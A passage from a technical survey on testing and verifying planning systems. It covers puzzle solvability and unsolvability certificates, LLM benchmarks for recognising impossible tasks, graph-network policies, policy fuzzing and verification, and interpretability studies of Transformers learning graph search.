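4 5 6
7 8 _
```

which has none. A horizontal move doesn't change the reading order. A vertical move carries a tile past exactly two others, so the number of inversions changes by two or stays the same. An odd number therefore remains odd forever. Swapping 7 and 8 in the goal gives a board with one inversion, so no sequence of moves can solve it. On a four-by-four board, a vertical move passes three tiles, and the count has to include the row of the empty square, as Cut the Knot's *Sam Loyd's Fifteen* explains.

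The rule makes it easy to build matched pairs of solvable and unsolvable boards. Swapping two tiles on a solvable board always makes it unsolvable, with no obvious change in how it looks. The evaluator then asks the model to give a plan or say that none exists. An evaluator who shuffles tiles at random without checking the rule will produce unsolvable puzzles by accident, as happened with River Crossing.

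A model can tell whether an 8-puzzle is solvable by counting the inversions among its 28 pairs of tiles, so a correct answer does not prove that the model searched. To test search, the evaluator should also use tasks where no simple rule gives the answer, such as mazes in which one extra wall cuts off the goal. An exhaustive classical search can confirm that these tasks are unsolvable.

### How a planner proves that no plan exists

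The simplest proof that a task has no plan is an open list that empties before the search reaches the goal, as in the maze with (0,0) and (1,1) walled off. Many planners can also prove this without exploring all states, by simplifying the task to a delete-free one, where facts never become false. The simplified task is easier, so if the goal is still unreachable, the original task has no plan.

This simplification can't prove that an 8-puzzle board is unsolvable, because it keeps each tile on its old squares as it moves, so every tile can soon be on every square at once. The 8-puzzle is small enough to search exhaustively, but the 15-puzzle has about 10 trillion boards reachable from any start. Christen, Eriksson and colleagues (2022) recount in *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions* that a dentist in 1880 offered a $25 set of teeth to anyone who could solve a 15-puzzle with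 two tiles swapped, which is impossible.

The method automates the parity argument. A separating function gives each state a value that no action changes. If the start and the goal have different values, the goal is unreachable. For the sliding-tile puzzle, the value is 0 if the number of inversions along a winding path through the board is even, and 1 if it is odd. The program found such functions from the PDDL descriptions of sliding-tile puzzles, Lights Out and Peg Solitaire. In theory, every unsolvable task has a separating function, but it may be far too large to find. The parity version worked in only a few domains.

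A program can check a plan by executing it, but a bare statement that no plan exists offers nothing to execute. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, therefore had a planner output a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. The start state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
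3. Every action applicable in a state of the set leads to a state that is also in the set.

No plan can leave such a set, so none can reach the goal. In the walled-off maze, the set is {(0,2), (0,1)}. For the 8-puzzle, it can be "all boards with an odd number of inversions", which is a short description of 181,440 states. Eriksson and colleagues report that producing certificates added a tolerable amount of work and that checking them was practical. Every unsolvable task has a certificate, but some certificates must be exponentially long unless NP = PSPACE.

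*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to actions that take time. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends it to proving that a plan is optimal, with certificates that a standard proof checker can verify.

An evaluator can ask a language model for a certificate too. If the model describes such a set and a program confirms the three conditions, the answer is proven correct, no matter how the model found it. A correct answer without a certificate may be a guess, but the missing certificate doesn't prove that it was, because writing one is a separate task.

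### False claims of impossibility and invented plans

A test with solvable and unsolvable tasks can reveal two opposite errors, which a single accuracy score would combine.

| Task | Model returns a plan | Model states that no plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | correct if the plan is valid | false claim of impossibility |
| Unsolvable | invented plan | correct |

A validator catches every invented plan but not a false claim that no plan exists, which someone can refute only by finding one. The false claim can harm a user more than an invented plan, because the user may stop looking. Runs that end without an answer belong in a separate count.

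Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues scored both errors. They made ten of their 50 tasks unsolvable with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that loops back on itself. They tested each of four models with each of nine prompting methods or agent designs, for a total of 360 runs on unsolvable tasks and 1,440 on solvable ones.

| Result | Runs | Share |
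|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task, correctly recognised | 32 of 360 | 8.9% |
| Solvable task, falsely declared impossible | 1 of 1,440 | 0.07% |

When these models stated that no plan existed, they were right 32 times out of 33. But they rarely said so, and a model that never declares a task impossible would make no false claims, so the low rate of false claims isn't evidence of careful checking. Of the 22 correct answers by models that wrote complete plans, 13 came from one task, in which a robot has no free gripper and can never pick up a ball. This is clear from the start state without any search.

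The four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old and don't use long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a somewhat better result for o1-preview, which recognised 27 per cent of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Newer models do better on at least some kinds of problem. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a benchmark of planning requests in Bangla, reports that GPT-6 Luna's accuracy at making plans fell from 96 per cent on easy instances to 69 per cent on hard ones, while its ability to recognise infeasible requests was more stable. The requests include choosing items within a budget and coordinating appointments, where adding up prices or comparing times may often be enough to detect a conflict. The result may therefore not carry over to tasks where the model must explore many states.

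Combining solvable and unsolvable tasks in one score can also distort a comparison of models. In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of valid plans, 77 per cent, but largely because it was better at recognising tasks without a plan. A reader who saw only the combined score would conclude that it was better at constructing plans.

### Facts and actions that can never occur

The same ability is useful during a search, because a model can safely skip a branch if it recognises that the branch cannot lead to the goal. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with open questions about 13 planning domains. In one type of question, the model must name a fact that can never become true from the current state, and in another, an action that can never become applicable. If there is none, the correct answer is "None".

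If a fact isn't on the stored list of answers, the benchmark checks it by running a classical planner with that fact as the goal. For an action, the goal is the action's preconditions. If the planner finds a plan, the model was wrong to call the fact or action impossible. There are 130 questions of each type.

| Model | Unreachable fact | Unreachable action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 1% |
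| o1-preview | 66% | 12% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 68% | 13% |

Actions are harder partly because all the preconditions must hold in the same state. Each might be reachable separately even if the combination is not. Even the few correct answers are weak evidence of search. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers about actions, nine were "None", and in four the model recognised that a block cannot be stacked on or unstacked from itself. The questions about facts also have easy answers, because a model needs to name only one unreachable fact and many are obvious, such as a location being in a different city.

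The scores may also underestimate the reasoning models. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which leaves little room for long reasoning. DeepSeek R1 scored below DeepSeek V3, a model without long reasoning, on six of the benchmark's eight question types.

One of those question types asks for every applicable action, which tests completeness for a single expansion. On these questions, o1-preview gave exactly the right list 44 per cent of the time. Kokel and colleagues calculate that its score would rise to 57 per cent if lists that omitted some actions but invented none earned partial credit. A search that used such lists would be sound but incomplete.

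In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the benchmark with newer open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on questions about single actions and their effects, but hardly changed the ability behind the questions about reachability. The researchers also gave the models files for recording states waiting to be explored, visited states and dead ends, like the open and closed lists of a classical search. Seven of the eight models that could use these files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

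They then tried to find out which part of the task caused the failures, using Qwen3.5-27B.

| Method | Unreachable fact | Unreachable action |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.9% | 6.9% |
| The model writes a program that lists the reachable states | 35.4% | 7.7% |
| The prompt includes a correct and complete list | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read a list of what is reachable but cannot produce one. The experiment supports this only in part. Giving the model the complete list raised its score on questions about facts by 13 percentage points. Even with the list, though, it got 30 per cent of those questions wrong and 90 per cent of the questions about actions, so searching is evidently not its only difficulty. The programs usually failed because the model had translated the task incorrectly. Across all eight types of question, the program listed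 the states correctly in 325 of 1,040 cases, and all 325 led to a correct answer.

The question format can hide these failures. The models' average accuracy on unreachable actions was 63 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time on a balanced set, but 2.8 per cent when they had to name an action. A test of completeness should therefore require the model to find the unreachable action itself, since a planner is not given a list of candidate answers.

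## Testing on larger and unfamiliar problems, and hunting for failures

A system can pass every test and still fail on instances that the sample missed. If it fails on a fraction p of all instances, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, so a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

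| Tests passed, with no failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The bound applies only to new problems from the same source. The A\* program that tests for the goal too early would solve a million mazes correctly and still return a longer route than necessary on the map of Romania. To learn how a system performs on other kinds of problems, an evaluator has to change the test problems, search deliberately for failures, or prove something about the system.

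### Size, structure and names

Most tests of generalisation involve training a model on small instances and running it on larger ones, but size and structure can change together. Forty blocks may all lie on the table or stand in one tower, and a network may handle the first case and fail on the second. An evaluator should therefore vary the number of objects and the length of the longest chain separately. Structure can matter even at a fixed size. For example, models trained on one kind of 30 × 30 maze failed on another.

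Renaming objects is a different test, because it leaves the problem unchanged. The evaluator runs each instance several times with the object names shuffled, so that b1 might become b7. If a deterministic system solves one version but not another, its success depends on the names or on the order of the objects in the input. Unlike obfuscation, shuffling doesn't make the text harder to read by adding meaningless strings.

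### How a graph network reads a state

A general policy is meant to solve every instance of a domain. Many researchers, including Ståhlberg and colleagues, use graph neural networks for this because these networks accept any number of objects.

1. Each object gets a vector of 64 numbers. In the maze, the objects are the cells.
2. For each true fact, such as (adjacent c02 c01), a small network computes a message to every object in the fact from the current vectors of those objects. All facts of one kind share the same small network. The goal enters as extra facts.
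3. Each object takes a smoothed maximum of its messages and uses the result to update its vector.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run 30 times. Each round is one layer.
5. The network combines all the vectors into one number, its estimate of the distance to the goal. The policy moves to the successor with the lowest estimate.

None of these steps uses an object's name, so shuffling the names should make no difference. Two minor details of the design could still change the result, because half of each starting vector is random and the policy breaks ties by taking the first action listed. Later versions of the network start from zeros, which removes that source of randomness.

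The test instances were mostly well beyond the training range.

| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in the test | Solved without a visited-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 of 120 |
| Visitall | 4–16 | 25–121 | 11 of 14 |
| Spanner, without dead ends | 6–33 | 22–320 | 24 of 41 |
| Reward | 9–100 | 225–625 | 3 of 15 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 0 of 28 |

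The plans were also short. On 35 Miconic instances with known optimal plans, the policy used 1,170 actions in total, compared with 1,164 for the optimal plans. In Blocks, the policy solved all 20 instances, but that would not rule out a 14 per cent failure rate even if the competition's instances were a random sample.

The result in Blocks also depended on what the network learned to estimate. One training method penalised departures from V(s) = 1 + min V(s′), where V is the estimate and s′ ranges over the successors of s. Only exact optimal distances satisfy this everywhere. The other required only V(s) ≥ 1 + min V(s′), so some successor always has an estimate at least one lower, and repeatedly moving to such a successor reaches the goal. Networks trained with the first method solved none of the 20 Blocks instances, and those trained with the second solved all of them. Optimal planning in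 Blocks is NP-hard, so exact distances are much harder to learn than estimates that only need to lead to the goal.

### Failures that the network's design explains

Some failures follow from the architecture, and more training would not remove them. Each layer carries information only between objects that share a fact, so a network with 30 layers cannot compute distances greater than 30. The larger Reward and Spanner instances require such distances. For Spanner, Ståhlberg and colleagues added facts stating which locations lie ahead of others, so that the network could count locations instead of tracing a path. Without the visited-state check, a ten-layer network solved 8 of 36 instances, while a two-layer network with the extra facts solved all 36.

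Logistics has a different problem. Suppose package 1 is in truck 1 and has to go to location 1, and package 2 is in truck 2 and has to go to location 2 in the same city.

- In state A, each truck is already at its package's destination. Unloading both packages takes two actions.
- In state B, the trucks have swapped places. Each has to drive before unloading, which takes four actions.

In states A and B, every package is in one truck and has one destination, every truck carries one package and is at one location, and every location has one truck and is the destination of one package. If all vectors start at zero, all packages receive the same messages in every layer, and the same is true among trucks and among locations. The network must therefore give A and B the same estimate, although one needs twice as many actions.

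To tell the states apart, the network would have to follow a chain from a package to its truck to the truck's location, and check whether that location is the package's destination. This involves three objects at once. In general, these networks can distinguish two states only if some formula of C₂ does. C₂ is first-order logic with only two variables, plus the ability to count.

*Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* extends the standard network by giving a vector to every pair of objects. Additional facts connect the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) to the pair (a, c), so the network can itself chain relations through a shared object. The main example is a grid whose objects are the rows and columns instead of the cells. In this representation, finding a path around obstacles requires relating three objects, because a move from (x, y) to (x, y′) involves x, y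 and y′. The standard network can compute only Manhattan distances on this grid, which ignore obstacles.

| Domain | Standard network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation with rows and columns | 60% | 100% |
| Visitall with rows and columns | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Logistics | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Grid, with keys and doors | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gripper | 18 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

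All these runs used a visited-state check except those for grid navigation, where a wrong estimate could send the robot backwards and into a loop. Gripper does not need the extra power, and the loss there probably came from the large number of messages slowing training. The Edge Transformer, another architecture, can in theory express everything the navigation task requires, but it solved only 4 per cent of those grids and no Logistics instances. Expressivity theory therefore cannot predict that a network will succeed, although it can prove that one must fail.

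### Lookahead and width

A short search before each decision can avoid some of these limits. Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, use a search called IW(1), for "iterated width". It searches breadth-first from the current state and keeps a new state only if some fact is true in it for the first time in the search. The number of states kept therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of facts. The network scores all of these states, and the program executes the actions that lead to the best-scoring one, counting the whole sequence as a single jump.

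In the maze, every new cell makes a new "at" fact true, so the lookahead reaches the goal and the network only has to choose it. In Delivery, where an agent carries packages across a grid, n packages need 2n jumps however large the grid is. In state B of the Logistics example, the lookahead finds a state in which package 1 is at its destination, marked as an achieved goal, so the network does not have to trace the package through its truck.

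With thousands of objects, even IW(1) becomes slow. A Blocksworld instance with 488 blocks has about 238,000 possible facts of the form "x is on y". The new version splits each of these into "x is on some block" and "some block is on y", which leaves 976 to track. It doesn't split facts that appear in the goal. The lookahead may now discard a state that leads to the next subgoal, so it loses the guarantee that IW(1) has on the simplest problems.

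Aichmüller and colleagues trained on Blocksworld instances with up to 20 blocks and tested on instances with up to 488 blocks. The table gives the number solved out of 90 in each domain.

| Domain | Policy with jumps | Policy with single actions | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 76 | 57 |
| Transport | 86 | 74 | 72 |
| Satellite | 88 | 51 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 27 | 78 |
| Childsnack, making and serving sandwiches | 64 | 41 | 36 |
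| Sokoban | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All ten domains | 668 | 519 | 586 |

The jumps help most in Satellite and Rovers, which need more than C₂. The total of 668 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tested five trained versions and reported the best result. A stricter method would choose one version using separate validation instances and run only that version on the test. The policies with jumps also had an hour per instance, while those with single actions had 15 minutes. Both kinds of policy used a visited-state check.

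All 13 Sokoban successes came from the easiest third of the instances, which the paper attributes to the complexity of the domain. It attributes the failure in Floortile to a training method that learns little from failed attempts. This second explanation is plausible, since another network from the same research group, trained with the help of search, solved 20 per cent of the competition Floortile instances as a policy alone, without search at test time.

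### What counts as a bug

A coverage test runs a policy only from each instance's start state. Action-policy testing looks for other states from which the policy does badly. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, define a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. There are two versions of the definition:

- If only reaching the goal matters, a bug is a solvable state from which the policy never reaches the goal.
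- If cost matters too, a bug is also any state from which the policy's plan costs more than the cheapest one.

When a policy pushes a Sokoban box into a corner where it gets stuck, the bug is in the position before the push. The resulting position doesn't count as a bug, because no policy could solve it.

Under this definition, whether a state is a bug depends on the whole run, not just the next action. Suppose two neighbouring states are each one step from a goal, but the policy moves from each to the other. Either move could be part of a successful plan, so neither is a mistake by itself if any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable. Together they produce an endless loop, so both states are bugs.

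### Fuzzing and oracles

To find candidate states, Steinmetz and colleagues use fuzzing, a method from software testing that makes random changes to an input.

1. Put the start state in a pool.
2. Pick a random state from the pool and take a random walk of one to five actions, avoiding states that a quick check proves unsolvable.
3. At each step of the walk, favour actions after which the policy needs many steps to reach the goal. If the policy fails after an action, set the resulting state aside for step 4 and continue the walk with a different action.
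4. Add the last state of the walk, and each state set aside, to the pool if it contains a pair of facts that no state in the pool has.
5. Repeat until the pool has 200 states or five hours have passed.

An oracle then has to confirm that a state is a bug, which is as hard as planning itself. If the policy's plan costs 20, only a plan that costs less proves the bug. An admissible heuristic cannot prove it because it gives only a lower bound. If the heuristic puts the remaining cost at 12 or more, the cheapest plan may still cost 20. A heuristic value of 20 would prove that the state is not a bug.

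One of the oracles is a program called Aras, which tries to shorten the policy's plan. Another explores every state within two steps and runs the policy again from each. A third applies to problems where every action can be undone. For example, the policy might need 10 moves from one state and 15 from a state two moves away. Returning to the first state and following the policy from there would take only 12 moves, so the second state is a bug.

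Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets, a type of neural policy, on instances the policies had already solved. Every state in Blocksworld, Satellite, Scanalyzer and Transport is solvable, so any test state from which a policy fails is a bug.

| Domain | Instances solved by the policy | Test states per instance | Failures on solvable states, per instance | Solved states with a cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
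| Scanalyzer, conveyor belts in a greenhouse | 50 of 50 | 64 | 45 | 16% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 58 | 0 | 90% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 143 | 0 | 0% |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 145 | 116 | 57% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 114 | 105 | 75% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 151 | 100 | 49% |

The policies for Scanalyzer, Gripper and Spanner all had perfect coverage, so coverage could not distinguish them. The fuzzer found no solvable state from which the Gripper or Spanner policy failed, but the averages imply that it found about 2,200 such bugs across the 50 Scanalyzer instances.

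The fuzzer is designed to find bad states, so these counts are not failure rates. In Scanalyzer, an average of 28.5 per cent of each instance's test states were failures of this kind when the random walks favoured states with long runs, and 4.0 per cent when they did not. Some of the states may never occur in use. Many bugs also share a cause, because every state from which the policy goes on to make the same bad decision counts as a separate bug. The 116 bugs in an average Blocksworld instance form only about eight connected regions.

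Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that testers should look for different kinds of failure instead of as many failures as possible. Their search keeps test cases that make the policy behave in new ways. In three case studies, it found more diverse faults than an existing method, without using a larger test budget.

### Metamorphic relations

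A tester can sometimes confirm a bug without a planner by comparing two runs of the policy. If the policy solves a maze but fails after a wall is removed, it has a bug in the easier maze, because the old route still works there. If it still succeeds but takes more moves than before, the bug is that its new route is longer than necessary. Both checks use what software testers call a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input.

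*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to policies for three games with obstacles. In one, a car drives along a two-lane highway, and removing other cars makes the task easier. When the policy fails in a test state, the program tries up to 500 slightly harder versions, and a success in any of them proves the failure was avoidable. When the policy succeeds, the program tries 500 slightly easier versions and looks for failures. The method found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained policies.

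In games with random events, the program repeats the same events in both runs, since otherwise the policy could fail through bad luck. But a decision that leads to a crash in one sequence of events may be the best choice on average, so such a failure is not always a true bug. Eniser and colleagues report that most of the states they found this way were true bugs.

They designed the easier and harder versions by hand. In classical planning, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut and colleagues, 2023) derives them automatically from simulation relations, which identify pairs of states where one can match whatever is possible from the other. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends policy testing to reinforcement learning. Tools are still scattered, but *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues,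 2026) offers a common framework for several of these methods.

Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A policy that fails on every maze never turns a success into a failure, so it passes the wall test. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

### Proving that a network is safe

Testing can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain, so formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Vinzent and colleagues (2022) that uses predicate abstraction. The method groups states by which conditions they satisfy, and connects one group to another if the policy can move from some state in the first to some state in the second. If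 no path leads from the start to an unsafe group, the policy is safe.

For example, an agent might start at cell 0 on a line and have to stay out of cell 10. The other cells are divided into two groups, 0 to 5 and 6 to 9. If a solver proves that the network never moves right from any cell in the second group, the agent can never reach cell 10. But the method can raise false alarms. If the network would move right at cell 9 but always stops at cell 6, the agent is safe, but the method raises an alarm because the second group contains a cell with a move to cell 10. Splitting the group into smaller ones removes the alarm.

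Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on planning problems with added unsafe conditions and actions with uncertain outcomes. It did better than both listing all the states and using an abstraction that ignored the policy. The method needs the network's weights, a formal model of the problem and a set of conditions that a person has to supply, and most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks, which use one simple kind of unit. Mazouni and colleagues give no network sizes, so we can't tell from their account whether the method could handle a large model.

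Among the other methods in the review, Corsi and colleagues (2021) divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate the share in which the network's choice breaks a rule. Their method needs no model of what the actions do, but it checks single decisions rather than whole runs. Akintunde and colleagues (2019) verify networks with memory, but only for a limited number of steps, and their method scales poorly.

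These properties all concern safety, so the proofs do not establish that the policy reaches the goal. A policy that never moves may be safe. A network with a fixed number of inputs also handles only one size of problem, so a proof about it cannot cover a whole domain.

### Rules that provably solve a whole domain

An alternative is to replace the network with a policy that people can read. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn such policies as short lists of rules. Their proofs rest on a theorem that a policy solves every instance in a class if and only if it has three properties in all of them:

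- It is closed: it always offers a move in any solvable state it reaches, unless the goal already holds.
- It is safe: it never reaches a state from which the goal is unreachable.
- It is acyclic: it cannot go on forever.

In their Gripper example, the robot must take all the balls to room B. The number of balls in room A is n, and the number the robot is holding is m.

1. If n > 0, pick up a ball in room A, so that n falls.
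2. If m > 0, drop a ball without changing n. This is possible only in room B.
3. If the robot is in room A and m > 0, go to room B.
4. If the robot is in room B and m = 0, go to room A.

No rule increases n, so it can change only finitely many times. While n stays the same, no rule increases m, so it too can change only finitely many times. While both stay the same, the robot can change rooms at most once, because going to B requires m > 0 and going to A requires m = 0. Every run therefore ends, however many balls there are.

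The policy is also closed. In room A, the robot can leave if it holds a ball, or pick one up if it holds none and some remain. In room B, it can drop a ball or go back for another. If it is in room A and no balls remain there or in its grippers, the task is done. Gripper has no dead ends, so the policy is also safe and solves every instance.

The learning program starts from plans that a classical planner finds for training instances. It selects features, such as n and m, that separate good moves from bad ones, and accepts only combinations whose form guarantees that every run ends. If the resulting rules offer no move in some state or lead to a dead end, it adds that case and tries again. The program can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of candidate features. It guarantees termination automatically, but someone still has to prove by hand that the policy is closed and safe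 beyond the training instances. The features usually have the same C₂ limit as graph networks.

Bonet and Geffner learn their rules from plans, not from a trained network. Even if someone extracted similar rules from a network, the proof would cover only the rules, and the network could still behave differently on some states. A program could make the proof cover the network's moves too by restricting the network to moves that the rules allow. In Gripper, the network could then choose whether to pick up a second ball before leaving room A, and every choice would still lead to the goal.

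## Looking for a search procedure inside the network

A network that passes every test may be searching, or it may have learned patterns that happen to give the right answers on the test problems. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge had an 8 per cent chance of being present. The networks nearly always got every pair right on new graphs of this kind, but almost never did on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even with more layers.

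The networks had partly learned a shortcut. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are usually connected by a path, so counting edges often gives the right answer. The shortcut fails when a graph consists of two separate groups, with every node joined to all the others in its group, and the networks failed on these graphs too. Testing on more random graphs would have done little to expose the problem, so researchers also examine what a network computes.

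### Learning to search a graph

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to name the next vertex on a path from a start to a goal. The input gives the start, the goal and a list of the graph's directed edges. In one example, the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The answer is 3, because 3 leads to 6 and the only other option, 4, leads only to 1. The graphs have no cycles, and the goal is always reachable.

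The measure of difficulty is the lookahead, the number of steps a model must search to be sure of its answer. The lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other branch, whichever is shorter, because a model can also find the answer by ruling out the other branches. In the example, both are two edges long, so the lookahead is 2.

Saparov and colleagues compared three kinds of training data:

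- **Naive:** random graphs, in which the lookahead is usually 1 or 2.
- **Star:** several chains leading out from the start, with the goal at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced:** graphs built so that every lookahead is equally common and simple shortcuts do not work.

Each model had six layers and saw 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The table gives accuracy on new graphs.

| Training data | Naive graphs | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
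|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

On naive graphs, three of the four models look equally good. At a lookahead of 20, two of them only pick at random between two vertices, because two branches of 20 edges nearly fill the input and leave no other options.

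### Extracting the computation

In each layer of a Transformer, attention operations copy information from one position in the input to another. Saparov and colleagues worked out which of these operations produce the answer to a particular problem.

1. They run the model and record its attention weights, which set how much each position receives from every other.
2. In the last layer, they change each weight that feeds the answer, first to zero and then to a large value. If either change makes the answer clearly less likely, they mark the operation as important.
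3. They repeat this in the earlier layers, looking for operations that affect the answer or the important operations in the last layer.
4. They replace a vertex number with one that isn't in the graph, or erase a position, to find out what information each important operation depends on.
5. Starting from the first layer, they keep the operations whose required information has already arrived and which lead on to the answer.

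In the models trained on balanced data, this revealed a procedure quite unlike A\*, which expands one state at a time. At each vertex's position, the network stores a set of vertices that can be reached from that vertex. Each layer enlarges this set by merging it with the set of a vertex at its edge. The network does this for all vertices in parallel, and it can also work backwards, collecting the vertices from which a given vertex can be reached.

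Saparov and colleagues counted a problem as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every vertex on the correct path to the answer. This was true of 92 to 99 per cent of problems for the balanced model, depending on the lookahead, but at most 5 per cent for an untrained network, so the method does not find merging in every network.

But merging does not guarantee a correct answer. The method also explained 88 per cent of problems with a lookahead of 5 for the model trained on naive graphs, which solves only 26 per cent of such problems. Unless the two samples differ greatly, that model usually merged sets along the right path and then chose the wrong vertex. Saparov and colleagues also accept that the models may use other algorithms or shortcuts alongside merging.

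Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. Interpretability methods can still expose faults. *MINAR* (2026) extracted a circuit for Bellman-Ford, a classical shortest-path algorithm, from one graph neural network and found a shortcut in another trained jointly on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search.

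### Why depth limits the length of a path

Suppose that after some layer, the set of every vertex contains everything within r steps. If u is r steps from v, then u's set extends r steps beyond u. By merging its set with those of all such vertices, v obtains everything within 2r steps. The first layer reads the edges, which gives r = 1, so after L layers the radius is at most

2^(L−1).

A path of D steps therefore needs at least 1 + log₂ D layers. In the three-by-three maze, the goal is three moves from the start. After one layer, the set for (0,2) includes (0,1). After two layers, it also includes (0,0) and (1,1). In the third layer, it merges with the set for (0,0), which contains the goal.

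Six layers could reach 32 steps, more than the largest lookahead in the experiment. However, only 69 to 86 per cent of the balanced model's merges used the largest sets available. Training never required the model to use them more often, which helps to explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at 16.

In the simplified Transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, the radius can triple with each layer. A node can attend to any node whose set overlaps its own, up to 2r steps away, and copy that node's set, which extends r steps further. After L layers, the radius is 3ᴸ. They prove that if no weight is negative, every such network fails on some graph with a longest distance of 3ᴸ + 1. Trained networks reached the same limit, although their weights could be negative. With two layers, they were over 99 per cent accurate up to nine steps and unreliable at longer distances. An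 evaluator who knows a network's limit can therefore test it with problems on either side of that limit.

The limit also shows that the failure on chains came from training. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, which two layers can handle. But some training graphs had longer distances, for which only the shortcut could give the right answer, so training strengthened the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs, the same kind of network solved the chains. Removing too many left only very short distances, and networks trained on those did not generalise to longer ones.

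### Larger graphs and written steps

Even with good training data, models struggled to learn the task on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of increasing maximum size, with 14 random starts for each size. As the maximum approached 50 vertices, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero, even after 236 million examples. Depth was not the obstacle, because eight layers could in principle reach 128 steps.

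Model size also had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to solve the task fully, in tests of models with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters on graphs with up to 31 vertices. Saparov and colleagues conclude that future Transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. This extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, and they acknowledge that much larger models or other training methods might succeed.

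Writing out the search removes the depth limit, because the model only has to choose one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues tested this with depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backs up to the last vertex with an untried branch. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs remained harder to learn. On graphs with up to 35 vertices, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total. Splitting each step into two choices, first a visited vertex and then one of its unvisited children, did not remove the difficulty with larger graphs.

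Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, show exactly how a Transformer can carry out such a search with two layers. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the end of every edge also carries its beginning. The second layer has two parts, called heads:

- The forward head gives a high score to each child of the current vertex and cancels the score of every vertex already visited.
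- The backtracking head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search first arrived.

The highest score therefore belongs to an unvisited child if there is one, and otherwise to the parent. Ma and Sojoudi prove that the highest-scoring move is always a legal depth-first move on any graph with the given number of vertices. Since depth-first search with a record of visited vertices is complete on a finite graph, a network with these weights is also complete, provided it always takes the highest-scoring move and has room to write the whole search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which one head suppresses children that have already been tried and another triggers backtracking from a wrong leaf.

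Extra layers let the network check whether the goal is near before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

### What a Transformer can express and what training finds

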